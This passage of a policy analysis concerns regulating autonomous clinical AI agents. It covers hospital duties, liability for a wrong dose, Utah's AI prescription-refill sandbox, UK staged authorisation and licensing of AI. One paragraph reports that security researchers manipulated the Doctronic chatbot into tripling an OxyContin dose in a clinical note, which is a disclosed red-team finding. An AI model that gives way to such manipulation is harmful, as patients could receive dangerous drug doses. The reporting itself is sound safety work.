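In its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also plans to favour interfaces between record systems and outside software that "move beyond read-only interactions". The rule mentions the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to other software. An agent needs write access to order a test, so hospitals may soon have more agents that can change records and less information about them.

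Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can insist on this, but a practice with four doctors probably can't.

The same article recommends recording how often people reverse an AI system's output, and gives an example from WISeR, a pilot in which AI helps to decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians had reviewed them. If the clinicians overturned no approvals, they reversed

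(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) ≈ 58%

of the cases that the AI had not approved. Nobody could have calculated this without a record of both decisions, and the public learned of it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

### What the NHS expects

DCB0160 is the deployer's counterpart to DCB0129, the NHS safety standard for makers. It requires the hospital or practice to have its own clinical safety officer, hazard log and safety case before the system goes live. The maker of the example agent cannot know whether anybody at a particular practice reads the agent's alerts on a Saturday, so the hazard of unread alerts belongs in the practice's log. DCB0160 has no provisions on autonomous action, but its method is general enough to cover it. Like DCB0129, it also applies to systems that are not medical devices.

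The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are a checklist for NHS buyers. The supplier answers questions on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, links with other systems, and ease of use. The buyer learns whether the supplier has a hazard log, but not which actions the product can take by itself.

NICE's evidence standards framework helps buyers judge whether a digital product is worth having. NICE extended it to AI in 2022 and expects stronger evidence for products that treat a condition than for those that only inform. Two of its 21 standards are particularly useful for agents. They require the company to define the level of professional oversight and to agree on a plan for measuring changes in performance. The maker of the example agent could state that no professional oversees it unless an alarm goes off, which would at least tell the buyer how much oversight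 to expect.

NHS Resolution, which covers NHS bodies against negligence claims, describes a spectrum from assistive to autonomous systems in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*. The guidance treats AI as a support for clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", but does not specify who can give that authorisation. NHS Resolution also expects clinicians to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, which they cannot do if an autonomous system makes the decision.

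### The deployer's duties under the AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will bind deployers of high-risk medical AI from August 2028. A hospital will have to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, it must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months.

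The six-month minimum for keeping logs under Article 26 is too short for injury claims. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 26, delete its logs after seven months, and no longer have them when a patient sues.

Article 26 also doesn't apply to most agents outside device law, because it covers only high-risk AI. The Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, but not ordinary scheduling. Changing a covered agent's settings carries a legal risk. A hospital that reconfigures the example agent to treat heart failure could take on the maker's duties, because it has changed the agent's intended purpose.

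The frameworks differ most on the features that are particular to agents:

| Framework | Autonomous action | Tool permissions | Log of actions | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | No | No | Data access only | No |
| US model card, until 28 December | Intended role in decisions | No | No | No |
| DCB0160 | No | No | Hazards and incidents only | No |
| DTAC | No | No | General security logging | No |
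| NICE | Level of professional oversight | No | No | No |
| NHS Resolution | Yes | A list of permitted uses | Audit trails and versions | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Human oversight | No | At least six months | Duty to suspend use |

A hospital that took all of this advice before adopting the example agent would need roughly the following documents.

| Document | What it would record | Main source |
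|---|---|---|
| Oversight plan | Who reads the alerts, and who does so during holidays | AI Act |
| Hazard log and safety case | Local dangers, such as unread weekend alerts | DCB0160 |
| Version record | The agent, language model and protocol in use on each date | NHS Resolution |
| Action log | Every message, test order and dose change, with the facts behind it | AI Act, NHS Resolution |
| Permissions | One drug, two blood tests, the current patient's record | None |
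| Stopping plan | Who can halt the agent, and who then adjusts the doses | AI Act, in part |
| Supplier contract | Test results, notice of updates, who pays for harm | NHS Resolution, Joint Commission and CHAI |

The list of permissions is the only document that no framework specifically requires, although it describes the most dependable protection against an agent's mistakes. Hospitals should write one anyway, because it takes an afternoon and lets them see at once when somebody has given the agent a new permission. Bisson and colleagues would also record who can reject an agent's decision, so that it is clear later who was responsible.

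### One wrong dose in an American court

Suppose the example agent's language model misses a patient's report that she nearly fainted, so the protocol raises her dose. Two days later, before anyone at the practice has seen her message, she faints and breaks her hip.

American courts have little experience with such cases. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) looked for court decisions about physical injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere, and found 51. To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby injured her.

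The patient's doctor signed the protocol but made no decision about this dose. The doctor might be negligent for setting the maximum dose too high, or for enrolling a patient who often falls, but neither happened here. The patient's lawyer would have to argue that no reasonable doctor would let this agent work unsupervised. That argument is plausible while such agents are rare, but it will become harder to make if many practices use them safely.

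A hospital or medical practice is liable for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested an AI agent or ignored the agent's alarms. A court may treat voluntary guidance as evidence of what reasonable care involves. If a hospital disregarded the Joint Commission's advice on monitoring, a patient's lawyer could therefore argue that it failed to take reasonable care, even though ignoring the advice broke no law.

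Against the maker, the patient could claim that the agent's design was defective. In many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer at an acceptable cost. Suppose the agent injures one patient a year, and a second AI system that reads every message would catch 67% of its errors, as in the earlier estimate. At $300,000 an injury, the second system would prevent about

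0.67 × $300,000 ≈ $200,000

of harm a year. If it costs $50,000 a year to run, a court could well find the design without it defective.

A medical product company accused of failing to warn a patient can often defend itself by showing that it warned her doctor, whom the law calls a "learned intermediary". That defence makes little sense if an autonomous agent deals with the patient without a doctor in between.

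A maker's liability also depends on how its device reached the market. The Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that went through the 510(k) route in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), but blocked most such claims over devices with premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The example agent would probably be in Class II, so its maker could not count on the protection in *Riegel*. The maker might still argue that software is not a product, and American courts disagree on this. If it won that argument, the patient would have to prove that the company had been careless.

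The language model's developer is the hardest to sue. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. A general-purpose model that misreads one message in a thousand is not obviously defective. If the developer broke a promise to announce updates, the agent's maker might have a contract claim, but that would not directly help the patient.

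### The same dose under EU law

The patient's claim against the maker would be easier in the EU. A new directive counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it in dispute whether software counts as a product.

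Liability is strict, so the patient must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The maker might argue that it told the practice about a 1% miss rate and that no software understands every message. The patient could answer that nobody told her, and that software that monitors patients for dizziness should recognise a near-faint. She is probably right, since the purpose of asking about dizziness was to prevent such falls.

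The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also addresses her lack of evidence. Under Article 9, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once her claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, Article 10 lets the court presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. These presumptions are especially useful with language models, because even the maker may be unable to explain why the model misread her message.

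If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the patient could claim from the model company as well as the agent's maker. Either would owe her the full amount, and no contract between the two companies could take away her right to claim it. The directive doesn't cover negligence by the doctor or the practice, which remains a matter for national law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI.

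### The gap in England

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how existing English law treats harm from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medical negligence. An NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital, cannot delegate its duty of care to software, so it is unlikely to escape liability just by arguing that the software was defective. Clinicians will struggle to show reasonable care if they don't understand a tool well enough, and they might even be negligent for not using a good one.

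The difficult case is when everybody used the tool reasonably but its output was wrong. A defendant will then argue that there was no negligence, and the patient may have to turn to the maker. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products, does not clearly cover software sold on its own. AI built into a scanner might count as a product, but the example agent might not. If it does not, the patient would have to prove that the maker was negligent, without the help that the EU directive gives.

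She is unlikely to succeed in a claim against the model company either. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But it is arguably foreseeable that a medical product will misread a symptom, especially if the developer advertises its model for health care.

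The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing product liability. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, expected the Commission to consult the public in the second half of 2026. For now, NHS Resolution considers claims far more likely to be made against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the developer.

#### The shared-responsibility model

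When the UK's National Commission asked for evidence on liability, between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group said the current law was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. They disagreed about who should be liable. Patient Safety Learning reports that some named the clinician, others the health care provider or the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability according to each party's role.

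In September 2026, the commission proposed a model in which manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators each have their own responsibilities. Contracts would set out the manufacturer's and buyer's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight", as HTN quotes the report. A "readiness toolbox" would help providers judge whether they can use a product safely. The commission also wants the health department to bring health bodies together so that patients can get redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.

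The government has accepted the recommendations, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). The proposal on contracts is useful because many disputes over a wrong dose will be about who promised to watch for it. But a contract between a hospital and a supplier settles only which of them pays, not whether the patient can claim. The commission proposes a meeting on that question, while the EU has passed a law. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection was disappointed by the lack of specific recommendations, although she welcomed the warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a machine's mistakes (Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*).

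### Does autonomy leave nobody answerable?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what they could control and foresee. In the example, the doctor did not choose the dose, and the agent's maker could not predict how the model would read this particular message. The agent cannot be punished or feel guilty, so apparently nobody is to blame for the patient's broken hip.

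The usual reply is that responsibility should move to the manufacturer as the clinician's control shrinks. The taskforce expects English courts to go some way in this direction. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening software, has done so.

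The reply is convincing about compensation. The maker could predict that its agent would misread some messages, and could measure how often, even though no one could have predicted this particular message. It is also the only party that sees errors across all its customers, can correct them everywhere at once, and can include the cost of injuries in the price. Strict liability was designed for such cases, because it compensates the patient even if no one was at fault.

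Matthias's point still holds for blame. A patient may want someone to explain the mistake and apologise, which an insurer's payment doesn't provide. A named clinician can do that without having caused the injury. This is perhaps the best reason to keep clinicians legally responsible for patient care, a position that participants at a Harvard Medical School event endorsed. It is a weak reason, though, to make them pay for errors they had no chance to catch.

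The maker should not pay for everything either. If the agent sent an alert about a patient fainting and the practice left it unread for a week, most of the responsibility belongs to the practice. Each party's share should depend on whether it could have prevented the particular error, which is another reason to keep the action log for longer than six months.

Greater liability for autonomous products gives makers another reason to add an approval button, so they can call the product an assistant and blame the doctor for missed errors. Courts can discourage this by asking whether the doctor had a realistic chance of catching the error. If the design hid the patient's message two screens away, the maker should still bear most of the cost.

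## Sandboxes, staged authorisation and licences for AI

Permission to sell a medical product and permission to practise medicine usually come from different authorities. In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell an insulin pump, and the states decide who may prescribe insulin. FDA clearance would therefore let a company sell the example agent to medical practices, but it would not authorise the agent to prescribe.

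### Who may prescribe

Under US federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed it. Each state decides who qualifies. Doctors and dentists can prescribe in every state, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants can do so under varying degrees of supervision. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, although Utah had waived its requirements for one company.

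The authorised insulin devices avoid this problem because a clinician has already prescribed the insulin. The patient has a supply at home, and the software decides how much to use. The example agent sends a new prescription to the pharmacy whenever it changes a dose, and a licensed person probably has to issue each prescription. The protocol signed by the practice's doctors may not be enough, because such protocols normally delegate work to nurses or pharmacists, who have licences of their own.

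The maker could probably avoid the rule by redesigning the product. A doctor could prescribe 5-milligram tablets with the instruction to take between one and four a day as directed, and the agent could then tell the patient how many to take. The patient would take the same dose and face the same danger, but the agent would no longer be writing prescriptions. Prescribing law is therefore an unreliable way to control which medical decisions software makes.

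In January 2025, David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would count an AI system as a practitioner able to prescribe if the state concerned authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and it has not become law. A similar bill from 2023 failed. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

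Requiring the consent of both the state and the FDA is sensible, because each knows things the other doesn't. But the bill doesn't specify how a state should supervise an AI prescriber, which drugs it may prescribe or what evidence it needs. The FDA's consent could also be a weak check. UpDoc obtained clearance without clinical testing because the agency considered it equivalent to an older dose calculator, and the same kind of clearance would satisfy the bill's federal condition.

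### Utah's prescribing pilot

In 2024, Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules for a company testing AI under supervision, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026, the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI system renews prescriptions. Earlier agreements covered a mental-health app for teenagers and software that assists with dental diagnosis, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

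The system covers about 190 common drugs, including drugs for high blood pressure, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026). It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The example agent changes doses, so it would need broader permission.

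Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases:

1. A doctor reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues renewals, and a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards.
3. The AI issues renewals, and doctors check a random sample.

The system becomes autonomous only in the second phase. Hooper Lundy reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before the system can enter that phase, and the state says the system must also have shown consistent safety.

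#### What 250 reviews can establish

If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, they could rule out a rate above about 1.2% (3/250). That limit is loose, because at 1.2% a system that renewed 10,000 prescriptions for one class of drug would make 120 dangerous renewals. Splitting the reviews by class is still a good idea. A thyroid drug and a blood-pressure drug need different checks because they have different side effects and interactions, so a good record with one is limited evidence about the other.

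The agreement rate also means little if the reviewing doctors see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion, because automation bias would inflate it. Some doctors could instead judge each request without seeing the AI's decision. This would take no extra time if they had to read the whole request anyway.

At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company got this figure from 500 urgent-care cases, in which patients have new complaints and many plans are acceptable. The right answer to a renewal request is nearly always yes, so a system that approved everything would also agree with doctors most of the time. The important measure for renewals is how many of the few unsafe requests the system catches.

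The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures for the renewal requests that the AI accepted and refused, with a separate rate of agreement between the AI and doctors for each group. An overall rate alone could hide unsafe approvals. If doctors would have refused 20 of 1,000 requests and the AI refused only 10 of those, overall agreement would still be 99%, but the AI would have missed half of the unsafe requests.

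#### The other terms

The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason. Before the AI deals with a request, Doctronic must tell patients that they are talking to generative AI, how the company will use their data and where to complain. It may not sell the data or use them for advertising. It must also send the state randomly chosen examples of successful and unsuccessful cases. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies against the company.

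Doctronic has to report harm from a renewal only if it "becomes aware" of the harm. Hospital doctors may never connect a patient's illness with an online renewal, let alone tell Doctronic. The state could reduce this problem by requiring the company to contact a random sample of patients a month after their renewals and ask about hospital visits.

The office cannot waive federal law, and the agreement states that Doctronic remains subject to it. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA choosing not to intervene. The Associated Press reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to. The FDA could change its position under a new commissioner or after a well-publicised patient death.

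#### Results and criticism

About three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office had heard favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but it had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

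These results are reassuring about the supervised service, but they are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without supervision. With a doctor approving every renewal, one would expect no serious incidents even if the system were mediocre. The disagreements are more informative. The company used a published method to rate their risk, but it did the rating itself, so independent doctors should rate at least a sample of them.

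In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The board also complained about how late it had heard of the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and it invited the board to examine the data. This is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's main worry that the AI will later authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The state has not published a numerical error rate at which it would refuse to move to the next phase.

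In March 2026, security researchers at the company Mindgard reported that they had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into, among other things, tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin in a clinical note. The state acknowledges that an outside test found vulnerabilities, but considers harm to typical users unlikely and says hard stops keep the system from dispensing controlled substances.

The hard stops are the stronger part of that reply, since an attacker is by definition not a typical user. Somebody who tricks the system into renewing his own blood-pressure tablets gains very little, so the limited list of drugs protects the pilot better than the model's resistance to manipulation does. If the state added sedatives or painkillers, people would have a reason to attack the system.

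Drug Topics (2026) quotes pharmacists' objection that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. In May, the state examined whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information that American prescribers routinely have when they renew a drug. That comparison is a fair way to decide whether the AI is worse than current practice, but a doctor who lacks a record may remember the patient, which the AI cannot do. The example agent is better placed than Doctronic's AI because it has both the patient's record and a blood-pressure cuff.

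Utah has since made a second agreement on prescriptions, with the psychiatry company Legion Health. The Doctronic agreement should expire in early January 2027 unless the state extends it.

### A federal programme to build agents

ARPA-H, the US health research agency, is paying companies to build agents that go further than Doctronic's. In January 2026 it launched ADVOCATE, a programme of about three years to develop agents for heart disease that patients can consult at any hour. The agents are meant to help manage heart failure, including by adjusting drugs. ADVOCATE also funds a separate agent to supervise the clinical one, and work with health systems that will try them out. ARPA-H selected UpDoc in September to develop an autonomous clinical system, probably as part of this programme.

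Utah started with a waiver and has left FDA authorisation aside, whereas ADVOCATE aims for it from the beginning. ADVOCATE's developers will therefore have to produce evidence that reviewers accept, which may settle several practical questions about agents sooner than the FDA's discussion paper does, including how to test an agent that adjusts heart drugs and whether one AI system can supervise another. The risk is that a government agency will want a product it has paid for to succeed, so FDA reviewers will need to judge the agents as strictly as they would a private company's.

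An ADVOCATE agent with FDA authorisation would still be subject to state prescribing laws. Its developers could keep doctors as the formal prescribers, use the range-of-doses approach or seek waivers state by state. A product that has to behave differently in each state would be expensive to test, which gives developers a reason to support the federal bill.

### Britain's learner plates

The UK is considering a national staged scheme. The National Commission, an expert group the MHRA set up in September 2025, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October. The acceptance covers less than it appears to, and some ideas associated with the commission were only discussed.

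#### What the commission discussed

At its February meeting, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare considered "earned autonomy", which would give manufacturers with a strong safety record a lighter review before sale. The term does not refer to the autonomy of AI agents. Members noted that the approach would depend on how well a manufacturer monitored its products after launch. The commission's *Summary minutes* (2026) describe the idea as theoretical and not under active development.

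In March, members discussed accrediting hospitals and practices that are ready for AI, so that they could use new systems earlier than others. According to the *Summary minutes* (2026) of that meeting, this idea was also not under active development. Members insisted that early access should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their systems are safe.

HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) reports, based on minutes HSJ had seen, that commissioners considered a discussion paper on agents in the spring. The paper proposed tiers of regulation based on how autonomous an agent is. Commissioners welcomed the tiers but wanted further work on other factors that should count. They also advised that agents should progress like human professionals and "demonstrate capability over time before being exposed to higher risk activities".

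The commissioners were right to ask for factors besides autonomy. If autonomy alone determined the tier, an agent that sends reminders unsupervised would face stricter rules than one that recommends chemotherapy doses to a doctor.

#### What it recommended and what the government promised

The commission recommended that the MHRA introduce staged authorisations, which it compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* explains that new models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and receive fuller authorisation once they had shown real-world safety and performance. HTN adds that this could involve partnerships with health care providers that are ready for AI. The commission also wants more use of sandboxes, and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

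The government makes a weaker promise in MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), which commits it to "exploring" staged pathways. A plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

| Idea | Discussed | Recommended in September | Promised in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | A route for earlier-stage AI | The MHRA should introduce it | To explore it |
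| Health care providers ready for AI | Accreditation with tiers | Partnerships for early use, and a toolbox for assessing readiness | To set out timing by spring 2027 |
| Classification | Tiers by agent autonomy | A new system based on clinical risk and life cycle | A consultation in 2027 |
| Sandboxes | Not a main topic | Wider use | A third phase of AI Airlock |

The order of these reforms matters. If the example agent qualified as Class I in Britain, its maker could declare compliance itself and would have no reason to volunteer for staged authorisation. The commission recognises that some self-declared products may need more oversight. But until classification changes, a staged route would mainly attract companies that already face an outside assessment, and would miss some of the products that most need oversight.

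#### AI Airlock

AI Airlock is the MHRA's sandbox for medical devices that use AI. Companies and regulators work through difficult questions together, often in simulations. Unlike Utah's sandbox, it does not waive rules to let patients use a product, and a product that takes part still needs the normal authorisation afterwards.

The MHRA has completed two phases of its sandbox. The first, a pilot, included software from Philips that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a tool from Automedica that answers clinicians' questions using NICE guidelines. Topics explored in the pilot included how to detect invented statements and how much explanation users need. The second phase included note-taking software from Tortus and a service from Numan for people receiving obesity treatment.

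The MHRA calls the pilot successful. So far, the pilot has mainly produced knowledge for writing guidance. It provides almost no evidence about whether patients are safe when an agent acts alone, because neither phase compared patients' outcomes under such an agent with those under ordinary care. Phase 3, which has three years of funding, will cover monitoring after launch. The MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November 2026. A dosing agent would be an excellent candidate, since the current rules for such products are weakest on monitoring.

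### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers agents in every industry and is voluntary. It asks organisations to do four things:

1. Assess the risks beforehand and limit what the agent can reach, including its tools and data.
2. Keep people accountable, with checkpoints where somebody must approve an action.
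3. Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, test it before launch and introduce it gradually.
4. Tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it responsibly.

Unlike the hospital guidance in the US and Britain, the framework treats an agent's permissions as central to safety. It also notes that people who approve many actions may stop paying attention.

The agentic framework does not set medical standards. The health ministry's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines*, first issued in 2021, set out good practice in medical AI for developers and hospitals, while the Health Sciences Authority regulates devices. A maker of the example agent would have to combine the three. The agentic framework would call for limits on the prescribing tool, and device rules would require evidence that the doses are safe, but the maker would still have to work out how many safe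 decisions justify a wider limit.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some scholars would go beyond staged authorisation of a product and license the AI system itself. David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel argued in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that regulators should treat clinical generative AI less like a device and more like a new kind of clinician. Patel formerly led the FDA's digital health work and later joined Google. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have also proposed a licence, with competence tests, a defined scope of practice, supervised work and continuing review.

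The case for licensing AI starts from a weakness in device law, which is that no regulator can test a conversational system on everything patients might write. The FDA's proposed competency tests are modelled on the exams used in medical training. A licence would add a period of supervision and could be revoked.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

The British commissioners' idea of progression from low-risk to high-risk work depends on competence carrying over from one to the other. A trainee doctor who handles routine appointments well has usually shown some judgement that will also help with harder ones, but an AI system may not have. 10,000 correct renewals of lisinopril barely test whether an agent would notice that a patient is too dizzy for a higher dose, because renewal decisions rarely depend on noticing this. Each new permission should require evidence from the new task, which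 the agent can gather by making the harder decisions silently while doctors treat the patients.

Errors also spread differently with AI than with doctors. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have 100 patients and a 1% chance of picking up a dangerous habit. On average, 10 doctors will do so, affecting 1,000 patients. If one AI model treats all 100,000 patients and has the same 1% chance of a dangerous fault, the average is still 1,000 patients, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that everybody is. Limiting how many patients a new version may treat would do more to prevent such widespread harm than an exam would.

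It is also unclear whether the licence would belong to the product or to its underlying model. A doctor remains the same person after a refresher course, but the example agent may have a different language model in six months. A licence tied to the product's name would then cover a model that no examiner had seen, while one tied to the model would expire at every update. Taking away the licence would also penalise the company rather than the system, so the incentive to behave well has to fall on the company, through fines, lost sales or liability.

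In some ways, AI is easier to oversee than a doctor. Examiners can test an agent on the same 3,000 cases every month, which no doctor would accept, and can read every conversation it has had. When they find a fault, the maker can correct it in every practice on the same day. A licensing board that relied on complaints and a test every ten years, as boards for doctors often do, would waste these advantages.

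The best parts of the licensing proposals are supervised practice, a narrow scope and the power to withdraw permission. A regulator with the legal power could attach all three to a device authorisation without a licence. A licence would mainly help with the American rule that only a licensed practitioner may prescribe. To license AI for this purpose, states would need boards that understand software, and companies might have to deal with 50 separate boards.

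#### The Dresden proposal

Oscar Freyer and colleagues, the Dresden researchers who consider device law poorly suited to agents, propose that regulators start with enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce some requirements for suitable agents. In the medium term, makers could choose a voluntary alternative pathway, in which regulators would give more weight to performance in use and adjust their requirements as data arrive. A company that behaved badly would have to return to the ordinary pathway. In the long term, regulators might qualify agents in a somewhat similar way to health professionals, granting autonomy only after an agent has demonstrated competence.

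The group thinks sandboxes are useful for learning but take too much of regulators' time to be used widely. Utah's experience supports this view. One agreement for one task has already involved monthly reports, a policy memorandum and a public dispute with the medical board, and a regulator could not do that for hundreds of agents.

The threat of a return to the ordinary regulatory route is useful, but enforcement discretion is the weakest part of the plan because it quickly removes a requirement without putting a test or a reporting duty in its place. This may do little harm if an agent only books appointments, but if it changes doses, regulators should open the alternative pathway before they stop enforcing the existing requirements.

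### The example agent on learner plates

Suppose a regulator let the example agent earn its permission to change doses. It could reasonably use four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Chooses doses that only evaluators see | 3,000 decisions without a dangerous dose, and a pass on sealed tests of symptom messages |
| Approved | Talks to patients and proposes doses, while a doctor chooses independently before seeing the proposal | Another 3,000 decisions without a dangerous proposal |
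| Checked within a day | Sends dose changes, which a doctor then reviews | A low rate of dangerous doses, and blood pressure at least as well controlled as in similar practices |
| Sampled | Sends dose changes, with alarms and random checks | None, but permission continues only while the results stay good |

At 110 dose decisions a day, each of the first two stages would take about four weeks. If the approved stage produced no dangerous proposals, the regulator could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. At that rate, the third stage would produce 40 dangerous doses a year. If doctors cancelled half of them before the patients collected their tablets, and 5% of the rest caused harm, one patient would be injured each year. That might be an acceptable limit for a supervised trial, particularly since untreated high blood pressure also injures people.

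The permission should not cover every patient at once. If only 2% of the 3,000 decisions concerned patients with poor kidney function, that would be 60 decisions, and even 60 without an error could rule out only an error rate above 5%. Those patients should stay in the approved stage until the agent has a record with them. The regulator should also treat actions separately. It might let the agent lower doses long before it lets the agent raise them, or the reverse if tests show that the agent lowers doses too readily.

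#### When to take permission away

The regulator could send the agent back a stage after three dangerous doses in any block of 3,000 reviewed decisions. An agent that met the target of one in 10,000 would break this rule in only 0.4% of blocks. One that was ten times worse would break it in 58% of blocks, and within two blocks 82% of the time. Stopping the agent after a single dangerous dose would be too strict, because an agent that met the target would still make about four a year and so lose its permission about every three months.

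Some events need a faster response. If the agent missed a clear warning of a stroke, the regulator should require doctors everywhere to approve its decisions again during the investigation, because the same model could receive the same message at another practice that afternoon. This is better than switching the agent off, since patients still need their doses adjusted. Practices must then have enough doctors available to take over the approvals, though they will be tempted to keep too few once the agent has worked well for a year.

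The regulator should also count failures to act. If more patients have uncontrolled blood pressure after three months than in similar practices without the agent, the regulator should not widen the agent's permission, however few errors the reviewers find.

Updates create the hardest problem. Showing that the agent meets the target of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean decisions, or nine months of work. If the model's owner replaces it every six months and each new version has to start again, the agent will never reach the last stage. The maker could keep a fixed version for several years but would miss improvements. A compromise would be to send each new version back to the approved stage for 3,000 decisions if it first did at least as well as the old one on the sealed tests. At two minutes a decision, this would take doctors about 100 hours twice a year, spread over all the practices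 that use the agent.

Someone with no stake in the result should decide when the agent moves to a stage with less supervision. The maker can sell more copies of an agent that needs less supervision, and the medical practice using it saves time, so both benefit from a generous reading of the evidence. The office running the sandbox may also want its pilot to succeed. The regulator could reduce this pressure by publishing the error limits before the trial starts and having outside clinicians classify the errors without knowing which stage the agent is in.
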